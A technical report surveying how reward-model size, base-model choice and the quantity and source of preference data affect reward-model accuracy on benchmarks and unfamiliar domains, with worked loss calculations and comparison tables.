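# How reward-model size and the amount of preference data affect accuracy on new domains

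## What does a reward model learn, and what counts as a new domain?

A reward model is a language model retrained to grade text. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that estimates how well people would like that answer compared with others. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that this procedure underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and for best-of-N selection, in which an assistant writes N answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

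The reward model stands in for human readers, who could not grade every answer an optimiser produces. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, concludes that the reward model is an imperfect substitute, especially outside the domain of its training data. This weakness is hard to avoid because annotators label a fixed set of answers, while users keep bringing new subjects and the assistant's writing changes during training. The obvious remedies are a larger reward model, or more and better labelled data.

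### From preference pairs to a score

The training data are preference pairs, each with a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label records only which answer was preferred. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair about Schrödinger's cat in which the two answers differ by one word. The chosen answer correctly explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, while the rejected one incorrectly says "entanglement" instead.

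A pretrained language model (the base model) ends in a layer that scores every possible next word or word fragment. To make a reward model, developers usually replace that layer with a linear layer that has one output. Training starts with the other layers unchanged, so they still hold whatever the base model learned about subjects such as physics or code.

Training then needs a rule that connects two scores to one label. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

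P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(*r*_rejected − *r*_chosen))

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model gives the annotator's label a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the same scores would give the label a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69, whichever answer the annotator chose.

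The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give exactly the same loss. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, and raw scores from two different reward models can't be compared. The formula also shows why wrong labels can do more harm than their number suggests. During training, each pair pushes on the score gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gives its label. In the example, that strength is 0.18 with the right label and 0.82 with the reversed one, so at that gap one wrong label cancels the push of between four and five right ones.

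### What developers can scale

"Scaling a reward model" can mean at least four things: using a base model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), training on more preference pairs, drawing those pairs from more varied sources, or curating the labels more carefully by checking, filtering and relabelling.

Published models rarely differ in only one of these quantities. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the data behind the main open families. ArmoRM was trained on roughly 700,000 pairs merged from eight sources, and the InternLM2-Reward models on 2.4 million unpublished pairs, mainly in English and Chinese. The Skywork team started with about 80,000 pairs. For its second generation, it gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after curation, but because of the cost it trained no model above 8 billion parameters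 on them. Its 8-billion-parameter model therefore differs from INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a larger model that used the earlier Skywork data, in size, number of pairs, range of sources and labelling method.

This is partly a matter of budget, since a team that spends its money on labelling and long training runs may have little left for a 70-billion-parameter model. It is also because merging datasets increases both the number of examples and their variety, while filtering reduces the number and raises the quality. Models of different sizes can also have different base models. In the first Skywork generation, the 27-billion-parameter model was built on Google's Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter model on Meta's Llama 3.1, so they differ in their entire pretraining as well as in size.

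The effect of size is easiest to isolate by comparing reward models of different sizes trained on the same data, such as the four Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen3, which range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Even then, the base models may differ in more than parameter count. Leaderboards are much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues at Skywork found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had learned from very similar data, so the 20 results provide far fewer than 20 independent observations.

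### Three senses of "new"

A reward model can meet something new in three rather different ways, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

The simplest kind of new domain is a new topic. For example, the training pairs may come from everyday chat, while the new prompt is about organic chemistry or a programming language the annotators never saw. The standard for a good answer is the same, but the model may not know enough to apply it.

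A new kind of preference changes the standard for a good response. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples: people want brevity in a summary but not necessarily in a story, and a request about violent crime calls for a flat refusal, while one about self-harm also calls for some care for the person. Extra knowledge doesn't settle such cases, because the model must have learned whose standard applies. *RMB* also ranks the top ten judges in its test separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two rankings have a correlation of −0.57. Ten is a small sample, but the negative correlation suggests that skill at one standard may come at the expense of the other.

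The last sense of "new domain" is the adversarial pair, in which the rejected answer looks good for reasons unrelated to its merit. The topic itself may be familiar. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the version with a one-word error 4.47. When Liu and colleagues kept the error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, the score rose to 4.66, so the extra length raised the score more than the error lowered it.

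### The main tests

A test for reward models is a set of prompts with answers whose ranking the test's authors fixed in advance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives the general form of the usual measure, ranking accuracy. Each prompt has one preferred answer and K rejected ones, and the reward model gets a point if the preferred answer outscores all K. Random scores succeed once in K + 1 tries, so chance is 50% for a pair and 25% when there are three rejected answers. (The paper goes on to argue that this measure is too coarse, since some ranking errors do more harm than others once training starts.)

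Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench largely from existing material. Its Chat section mostly pairs answers from strong chatbots with answers from weaker ones. Chat Hard consists mainly of pairs from LLMBar, a collection designed to fool language models that act as judges. Many of its rejected answers read well but respond to a slightly different prompt. In the Safety section, the preferred answers refuse dangerous requests and comply with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as those with trigger words. The Reasoning section pairs correct code or mathematics with faulty versions. The original overall score also included a fifth section of older preference sets, at half weight.

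A reward model can often pick out the better answer by its style when that answer comes from a better chatbot. RM-Bench was designed to address this problem. For most of its prompts, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both the good and the bad answer, then produced each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy averages the three in which the styles match, "Easy" the three in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and "Hard" the three in which the wrong answer does. A reward model that relied only on length and formatting would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, for an average of 50%. The average can therefore hide a reliance on style, and Hard accuracy is the relevant measure for adversarial pairs.

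*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a suite that measures human preference and correctness separately. The Preference part consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers to their own prompts. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover over 121 languages, and the scoring leaves out ties. The Correctness part takes prompts from five existing benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers from the same language model, and a program checks which are right. Reward models are scored on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and on best-of-K curves, which track how often the top-scored of K answers is right as K rises to 32.

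The same paper reports a baseline that judged by length alone. It averaged 46% on the Correctness pairs, near chance, but only 31% on the coding pairs. Reversing its choices would have given roughly 69% on the coding pairs, about level with the best reward models in the comparison. A score well above 50% therefore doesn't prove that a reward model has learned more than a surface feature such as length.

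RMB covers 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, with prompts mainly from WildChat, a log of real conversations with chatbots. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 14 language models on a five-point scale, and these ratings determine which answer wins. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4 on about 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs, so a reward model that matched every label in RMB would still disagree with a human reader about one time in four. RMB also has a best-of-N part, where the reward model must score the winning answer above every loser on a list of at least two, so random guessing succeeds at most a third of the time.

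RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), mostly asks the reward model to pick the one right answer from four instead of from a pair. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased queries from real users. Five of its six domains use plain accuracy: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, and focus (whether the answer stays on the prompt). The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". All the right answers must outscore all the wrong ones, and the score also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers. The 25% chance level of a four-way choice does not apply to Ties. With seven right answers and one wrong one, for example, a random order would put the wrong one last only one time in eight.

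JudgeBench is the smallest of the group, with 350 pairs. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o attempt hard questions several times and kept those it got right only some of the time. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect GPT-4o answer to the same question, so style is little help in telling which is correct.

| Test | Size | Chance level | What the labels rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
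| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | 50% | A mixture: correct code and mathematics, norms of refusal, quality of chat answers |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | 25%, except in Ties | Checks in mathematics and instruction following; language-model verdicts in factuality; rubrics in safety |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs | 50% | Taste: users' votes |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | 50% on pairs; on best-of-K, the share of right answers in the pool | Checkable answers |
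| RMB | Over 17,000 pairs, plus lists | 50% on pairs; at most 33% on lists | Taste, as GPT-4 rated it |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | 50% at each level | Checks in code and mathematics; annotators' fact-checks in chat; norms of refusal in safety |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | 50% | Checkable answers |

Comparing JudgeBench figures can be misleading because they are calculated in different ways. A reward model scores each answer separately, but Tan and colleagues prompted language models to judge each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random on each run would therefore get 25%, not 50%. Their overall figure also pools all 350 pairs, while the Skywork paper averages the four subject categories equally, which raises the same GPT-4o result from 56.6% to 59.8%. The test is also small, so the 95%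 margin of error is about five points either way on one model's overall score and about fifteen on the 42 coding pairs.

These tests have also become easier for recent models. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores above 90% on JudgeBench and above 99% on RM-Bench for some recent language models used as judges, while the best results in the 2024 papers were around 81% and 70%. These judges are prompted rather than trained to output a single score, but their results show that an older reward model's low score reflects a limit of that model and not of the task.

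### Why loss and accuracy can part ways

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scored higher, while the loss also depends on the size of the gap. In the Schrödinger pair, the preferred answer scored 4.48 and the other 4.47, which counts as fully correct for accuracy. But the Bradley-Terry formula gives the preferred answer a probability of only 50.2%, for a loss of 0.688, which is barely better than a blind guess.

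A reward model that orders eight pairs in ten correctly, with a gap of 1 between the two scores every time, has an accuracy of 80% and an average loss of 0.51. If further training widens the gap to 2 on the eight correct pairs and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss falls to 0.36 but accuracy stays at 80%. If training instead widens every gap to 4, accuracy is still 80%, but the loss rises to 0.82, worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer the same score. The model has become overconfident, so its two mistakes add much more to the loss. Such a model is poorly calibrated. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* describes a well-calibrated reward model as one that accurately predicts the probability that a person prefers one answer to another.

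Disagreement among people limits how accurate a reward model can be and how low its loss can go. If one in five readers would disagree with the majority on every prompt, no reward model can have an expected accuracy above 80% or an expected loss below 0.50 on their labels. Lambert and colleagues estimate that, for this reason, the accuracy limit on older human-preference test sets is between 60 and 70%. Near such a limit, a larger model may still improve its probabilities while its accuracy barely changes. Whether that helps depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N selection needs only their order, whereas an RLHF optimiser usually responds to their size too.

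### Unseen relative to what?

Whether a test is unseen depends on the pairs a particular reward model was trained on. RewardBench's mathematics pairs, for example, come from PRM800K, a public dataset of worked solutions. Tan and colleagues point out that many developers now train on this dataset, so the pairs may be a familiar domain for those developers' models.

A training set can overlap with a test even if it contains no exact copies. The two can share prompts but pair them with different answers, or they can share the website the prompts came from, the language model that wrote the answers, or the judge that rated them. For example, a reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings has an advantage on RMB, which also uses GPT-4 as a judge, even if every prompt is new to it, because it has already learned GPT-4's preferences. The tests also overlap with each other. RM-Bench takes its code prompts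 from HumanEvalPack and many of its safety prompts from XSTest, and RewardBench uses both sources too, so tuning a model to do well on either benchmark partly prepares it for the other.

Fresh test data can reduce leakage but does not rule it out. Frick and colleagues can collect new Arena votes at any time, which would remove most leakage from the old ones. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts of RewardBench 2 against twenty common evaluations of language models and ensured that none overlapped. This strengthens the claim that a high score predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice, since the two measurements share no prompts. But similar conversations may still appear among the millions of public pairs used to train a given reward model, and finding out would require checking that model's training set.

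## Do larger reward models judge unseen domains better on the same data?

### The first estimates

The earliest figures come from summarisation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid labellers to choose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post and trained seven reward models on their choices. The models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and the training sets from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the model size raised validation accuracy by about 1.8 points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1 points. At those rates, going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11 points, and going from the smallest training set to the largest adds about 3.

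Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did the same for dialogue. Crowdworkers chatted with an assistant built by the AI company Anthropic and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results on the helpfulness data:

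accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(*P* / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(*D* / 80,000)

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but it must be natural because log(64) is about 4.2 elsewhere in the paper. Doubling *P* therefore adds 0.007 × 0.693 ≈ 0.005, or about half a percentage point. Doubling *D* adds 0.015 × 0.693 ≈ 0.010, or about one point.

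Doubling model size raised accuracy more than doubling the data did in the 2020 study, but only half as much in the 2022 study. Noisy labels may explain why the size effect was smaller in 2022, but not why it fell below the data effect, because random label errors shrink both effects by the same factor. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, while Stiennon and colleagues agreed with their labellers on 77%. If a share *e* of the test labels is wrong at random, a reward model with true accuracy *a* will appear to have accuracy *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a real gain of two points shows up as one. The two groups also prepared their models differently. Stiennon and colleagues started from models that already wrote summaries, whereas Bai and colleagues first trained theirs on comparisons drawn from StackExchange, Reddit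 and Wikipedia.

The formula also did not fit other data. When Bai and colleagues trained on the Reddit summary comparisons from the 2020 study, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple trend fit the results. They suggest this may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries.

Both sets of rates measure accuracy close to the training distribution, because the held-out pairs came from the same collection effort as the training pairs. Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 study includes only a small test on a new domain, in which reward models trained on Reddit summaries judged summaries of news articles. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with the labellers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). The gain from the larger model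 is about 1.7 points per doubling of size, very close to the rate on familiar data. The larger model also did better on two sets of artificial pairs. When labellers made minimal edits to improve a summary, the smaller model preferred the edited version 79.4% of the time and the larger model 82.8%. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the smaller model preferred the original 92.9% of the time and the larger model 97.2%. These results come from only two models, but they are a first sign that larger reward models can keep their advantage in a new domain.

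When a new domain requires a different standard of judgment, a larger reward model still needs examples of that standard, but it seems to need fewer and to mix up the two standards less. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness pairs, and that one trained mainly to judge harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness pairs. They then varied the proportions of the two kinds of data. With larger models, average accuracy rose more steeply once the mixture contained a little of the second kind, and after that it depended less on the exact proportions. They also gave the harmlessness pairs ten times their normal weight in the loss, which raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one.

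### Size ladders on seven tests

The modern evidence comes mostly from size ladders, which are sets of reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. Liu and colleagues at Skywork scored three ladders on the seven tests described earlier. They trained two of them on the same 26 million curated pairs, one starting from Alibaba's Qwen3 models and the other from Meta's Llama models. The third is InternLM2-Reward.

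The model sizes are unevenly spaced, so raw gains are hard to compare. The table shows the gain per doubling of model size, based on nominal sizes.

| Ladder | Parameters (billions) | Average on seven tests | Doublings | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 0.6 to 1.7 | 70.9 to 75.2 | 1.50 | 2.9 |
| | 1.7 to 4 | 75.2 to 77.8 | 1.23 | 2.1 |
| | 4 to 8 | 77.8 to 79.3 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
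| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama | 1 to 3 | 72.3 to 77.1 | 1.58 | 3.0 |
| | 3 to 8 | 77.1 to 85.8 | 1.42 | 6.1 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 1.8 to 7 | 58.8 to 65.2 | 1.96 | 3.3 |
| | 7 to 20 | 65.2 to 67.1 | 1.51 | 1.3 |

The average score rises with each increase in model size. In the Qwen3 and InternLM2 series, the rate of gain also falls, to about half its initial value or less by the last step. Liu and colleagues trained three reward models on three similar subsets of their data during development, and the scores differed by up to 0.6 points, which gives a rough sense of the noise. The 1.5-point gap between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B is larger than that, but not by much.

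The gain per doubling of model size declines smoothly across the Qwen3 models partly because of one test, JudgeBench. The 4-billion-parameter model scored lower on it than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, and the score rose again at 8 billion. Without JudgeBench, the three steps in size add 2.7, 2.9 and 1.0 points per doubling, so the gain on the other six tests holds steady up to 4 billion parameters and then falls sharply. With only four models, it's hard to say which pattern is right, and I wouldn't extrapolate from either.

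In the last InternLM2 step, from 7 to 20 billion parameters, the reward model got better at picking the correct answer but slightly worse at picking the one that users or GPT-4 preferred. Scores rose on the tests with checkable answers, by 3.0 points on PPE Correctness, 4.9 on JudgeBench and 5.0 on RM-Bench. They fell by 1.1 points on PPE Preference, which uses people's votes, and by 4.2 on RMB, which uses GPT-4's ratings.

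The training pairs may overlap with these tests, and outsiders can't check the InternLM2 pairs because they are unpublished. Any overlap affects every model size trained on the same pairs, so comparing those sizes is safer than comparing model families. But larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, so overlap could still exaggerate the benefit of size.

### Up to 70 billion parameters

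There is less evidence for models above 20 billion parameters. Apart from WorldPM, a family of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on votes from web forums, it comes mainly from comparisons between two models.

The RM-Bench paper includes two such pairs from Tulu 2.5, a family released by the Allen Institute for AI. One pair was trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings by GPT-4. Its average RM-Bench score rose from 47.8% at 13 billion parameters to 62.8% at 70 billion, or 6.2 points per doubling. The other pair was trained on a mixture of preference datasets and rose from 59.2% to 63.0%, or 1.6 points per doubling. A reward model that scored only style would average 50% on this test, so the small UltraFeedback model had learned nothing useful for it, and much of that pair's gain was recovery from this failure. Changing the training data changed the score by 11.4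 points at 13 billion parameters and 0.2 points at 70 billion. In this case a larger base model made up for narrower data, though four models on one test are weak evidence for a general rule.

Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models for RewardBench 2 and report that the larger ones did better, which they attribute to stronger base models. Two of the models they started from, Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 SFT, come in both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Tulu 3 SFT is a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute fine-tuned on example answers.

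| RewardBench 2 domain | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B to 70B | Change | Tulu 3 SFT, 8B to 70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 76.4 to 88.3 | +11.9 | 60.6 to 83.1 | +22.5 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 to 69.9 | +8.2 | 57.9 to 67.8 | +9.9 |
| Factuality | 74.3 to 81.3 | +7.0 | 73.3 to 80.8 | +7.5 |
| Safety | 89.6 to 88.4 | −1.2 | 89.8 to 86.9 | −2.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 44.4 to 41.9 | −2.5 | 38.8 to 36.9 | −1.9 |
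| Focus | 90.7 to 86.5 | −4.2 | 88.9 to 77.8 | −11.1 |
| Average | 72.8 to 76.1 | +3.3 | 68.2 to 72.2 | +4.0 |

The averages rise by only 1.1 and 1.3 points per doubling, and much of that comes from Ties. Without Ties, the average gain over three doublings is about 1.5 points for Llama and 0.3 for Tulu. The same three domains improve in both columns and the same three get worse, so the pattern is unlikely to be pure chance. However, these model pairs are less tightly controlled than the Skywork ladders. Malik and colleagues varied the training data and settings as well as the base model and reported the best results, so the small and large models may not have learned from identical preference pairs. This could matter particularly for Focus and Safety, where they found that the Skywork preference data helped most.

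### Which domains gain from size?

The benefit of larger size is uneven among the Qwen3 reward models, even when they are trained on the same data. The upper part of the table gives results for the six domains of RewardBench 2, and the lower part gives results for the other six tests.

| Test or domain | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 38.9 |
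| Factuality | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 21.6 |
| Focus | 79.4 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 17.0 |
| Safety | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 9.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 5.4 |
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 8.5 |
| RM-Bench, average | 74.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 8.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 68.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 6.8 |
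| RMB | 74.5 | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 6.7 |
| JudgeBench | 67.6 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 5.8 |
| PPE Preference | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 5.3 |

Ties and Factuality account for about 60% of the improvement on RewardBench 2. Factuality probably improves because larger language models store more facts, and a reward model needs the right date to identify a wrong one. A good Ties score requires a model to identify the right answers and give them all similar scores. Even a small model can presumably identify the colours of the rainbow, but it may score red and green far apart because one is more common in its training text. Ties has only 102 prompts, so its figures are imprecise, but a rise of 39 points is far too large to be noise.

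Accuracy on the human votes in PPE Preference rises by only 5.3 points over nearly four doublings of model size. Qwen3-8B makes 15% fewer errors there than the smallest model, compared with 52% fewer on Factuality and 57% fewer on RewardBench. Disagreement among voters must account for part of this gap, but the Qwen3 models haven't reached the limit that disagreement sets. The 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, trained on the same pairs, scored 77.3% on the same votes, nearly seven points above Qwen3-8B.

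Accuracy on JudgeBench doesn't rise steadily with model size. It fell from 72.9% to 69.5% between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but that drop amounts to about nine of the test's 350 pairs, well within its margin of error. The subject scores are more informative. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 70.1% on knowledge questions and from 66.3% to 67.3% on reasoning, while mathematics was 82.1% at both sizes. This fits the Factuality result, where size also helped most when the judge needed to know facts. A reward model also can't work through a problem before it gives its score. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in writing first, judged 89.8% of the reasoning pairs correctly at its highest effort setting.

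The Llama ladder complicates this account. Its reasoning score was flat between 1 and 3 billion parameters, at 66.3% and 65.3%, but reached 75.5% at 8 billion. Precise instruction following on RewardBench 2 showed a similar pattern, at 45.6% for both smaller sizes and 66.2% for the largest. Mathematics on RewardBench 2 rose 18 points across the Llama ladder, from 59.6% to 77.6%, but only 5.4 points across the Qwen3 ladder. The smallest Qwen3 model already scored 71.6%, higher than the Llama model with five times as many parameters (69.4%). When scores barely rise with size in one ladder, the reason may therefore be that the smallest base model was already good at the subject, not that size doesn't help.

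### How much is the base model rather than its size?

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have nearly the same number of parameters, on the same preference pairs. The Llama model averaged 85.8 and the Qwen3 model 79.3. The Llama model scored higher on all seven tests, by between 2.7 points on RewardBench and 10.2 on RM-Bench. At the Qwen3 models' average gain per doubling in size, closing the 6.5-point gap through size alone would take about three more doublings, to roughly 60 billion parameters. At the gain from their most recent doubling, it would take more than four, to about 160 billion.

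Llama and Qwen3 reward models score about the same up to 3 billion parameters, and Llama is clearly ahead only at 8 billion. A line drawn through the Qwen3 scores gives about 73.0 at 1 billion parameters and 76.9 at 3 billion, while the Llama models of those sizes scored 72.3 and 77.1. The results at smaller sizes therefore don't support the conclusion that Llama models generally make better reward models than Qwen models.

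That suggests the jump among the Llama models, 6.1 points per doubling, is not due to size alone. The two smaller models come from a different release, Llama 3.2, so moving to the largest model changes the base model's training as well as its parameter count. Training settings may also have contributed. In development, the Skywork team used a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for 8-billion-parameter models than for smaller ones. In the final runs it used a single rate for every size and family, which may have suited some models better than others.

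A third possible explanation is how the data was curated. The team repeatedly searched for pairs similar to those its current reward model got wrong, and later used a reward model to decide which pairs to keep. If the reward model used in curation was built on Llama-3.1-8B, as the preliminary model in one of the team's data experiments was, the final 26 million pairs may suit that base particularly well. This is speculation, but repeating the curation with a Qwen-based reward model would test it.

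The same paper has results for five more base models trained on the curated pairs. Google's Gemma-2-9B averaged 82.8, 3.5 points above Qwen3-8B and 7.4 above the older Qwen2.5-7B (75.4). Like Llama-3.1-8B, it beat a Qwen model of similar size by a wide margin. Newer generations also did better at a given size. Gemma-3-1B averaged 76.3, more than Gemma-2-2B (74.0) and slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B, which has seven times as many parameters.

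These models form two more short ladders, with very different slopes. Gemma 2 gained 8.8 points between 2 and 9 billion parameters, about 4.1 per doubling. Gemma 3 gained 0.8 points between 1 and 4 billion, or 0.4 per doubling. The Gemma 3 figure may be misleading, because the paper labels the 1-billion-parameter model as instruction-tuned but not the 4-billion-parameter one. Comparing these five models with the main ladders adds some uncertainty, because three published reward models appear in both sets of results and their averages differ between the sets by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.1 points.

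In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models with between 0.5 and 10.3 billion parameters on the same small public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Unlike the Skywork team, they tried ten learning rates for every model and used validation accuracy to choose among the saved versions. In a second experiment, they trained the models to predict separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They tested the models from both experiments on RewardBench.

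To hold size roughly constant, they sorted the models into three bands (under 3 billion parameters, 3 to 6 billion, and 6 billion or more) and compared each with the Llama 3 model in its band, since Llama was the most common choice on the leaderboard. The best alternative beat Llama by 3% to 14%. These are relative gains, so 14% on a score of 70 would be 9.8 points. The bands are wide enough that some of the advantage could come from size. In the lowest, which runs from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, a model could have more than twice as many parameters as Llama's 1-billion-parameter model.

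Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently beat their Llama counterparts in this study, the reverse of the Skywork result. The choice of test doesn't explain the disagreement, because on RewardBench alone, Skywork's Llama-3.1-8B reward model still scored 96.4%, against 95.0% for Gemma-2-9B and 91.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining explanations are the training data and the training settings, which both differed between the studies. There seems to be no fixed ranking of base models, so the best one for a small dataset with carefully tuned settings may not be the best for 26 million pairs.

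Even models with identical pretraining can differ substantially. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from six versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different amounts of further training.

| Starting point (all Llama-3.1-8B) | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3, after further training on preference pairs | 81.6 |
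| Tulu 3, final version, after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 80.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 81.1 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 83.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 11.3 points with no change in size, mostly through better scores on Chat Hard and Safety. The later stages of Tulu 3 then reversed some of this gain. Malik and colleagues didn't find the same decline on RewardBench 2, where reward models built on the three Tulu 3 stages scored 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7. In their results, Meta's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B did best, at 72.8. The base model's earlier training mattered in both studies, but the best version to use differed between them.

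The base model matters most in domains where it is already skilled. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct did better in mathematics than their 70-billion-parameter models built on Llama, regardless of the preference data. The Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and this strength apparently carried over to the reward models.

If skills carry over, a developer might predict how good a reward model will be from the base model's published benchmark scores. Ahrabian and colleagues tried this with 33 common benchmarks and model details such as parameter count. Across the 40 models, several benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with the RewardBench score, but the top models on any one benchmark often did not make the best reward models. A statistical model that combined several measures identified the best candidates more reliably. Its fitting method,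 which discards predictors that add little, kept only five: two coding benchmarks, one on toxic language, one on instruction following, and the number of parameters. Size therefore helped to predict reward-model quality beyond what the four benchmarks captured.

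## Does adding more labelled preference pairs help by itself?

The early studies of summaries and dialogue found that doubling the number of comparisons added about one point of accuracy, but they measured this on pairs from the same collection effort as the training data. Extra pairs may help less on a new domain. Where the extra pairs come from may also matter, since developers who run out of one kind of label usually add somebody else's dataset.

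### More pairs from the same source

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four public datasets of roughly 30,000 to 200,000 pairs: UltraFeedback, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (HH-RLHF), a set of Chatbot Arena votes (LMSYS), and SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They trained reward models on growing portions of each dataset, using as base models OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (1 billion), and the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion). They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

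More data improved accuracy on the held-out pairs, but the rate varied widely between datasets. SafeRLHF had the highest average gain, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling depending on the base model. The reward models needed at least half of SafeRLHF to pass 95% of their final accuracy, compared with only 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF. For a reward model that ends at 70% accuracy, that threshold is 66.5%, so the last three quarters of a dataset like HH-RLHF would add at most 3.5 points.

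On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the preference data than the smaller models did. Anthropic's 2022 formula can't represent this because it assumes the same gain per doubling at every model size. Llama 2's chat version had already been trained on part of HH-RLHF, which could explain a small gain on that dataset, but the pattern also held on datasets released after that model. Perhaps a larger base model already contains more of the information in the pairs.

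On RewardBench, most scores barely changed as preference pairs were added, and some fell. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback gave the best results on Chat at every sample size, HH-RLHF on Reasoning and SafeRLHF on Safety. Shen and colleagues also report that 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs outperformed 140,000 HH-RLHF pairs, presumably on Safety. SafeRLHF is closer to that test, although HH-RLHF also includes harmlessness data.

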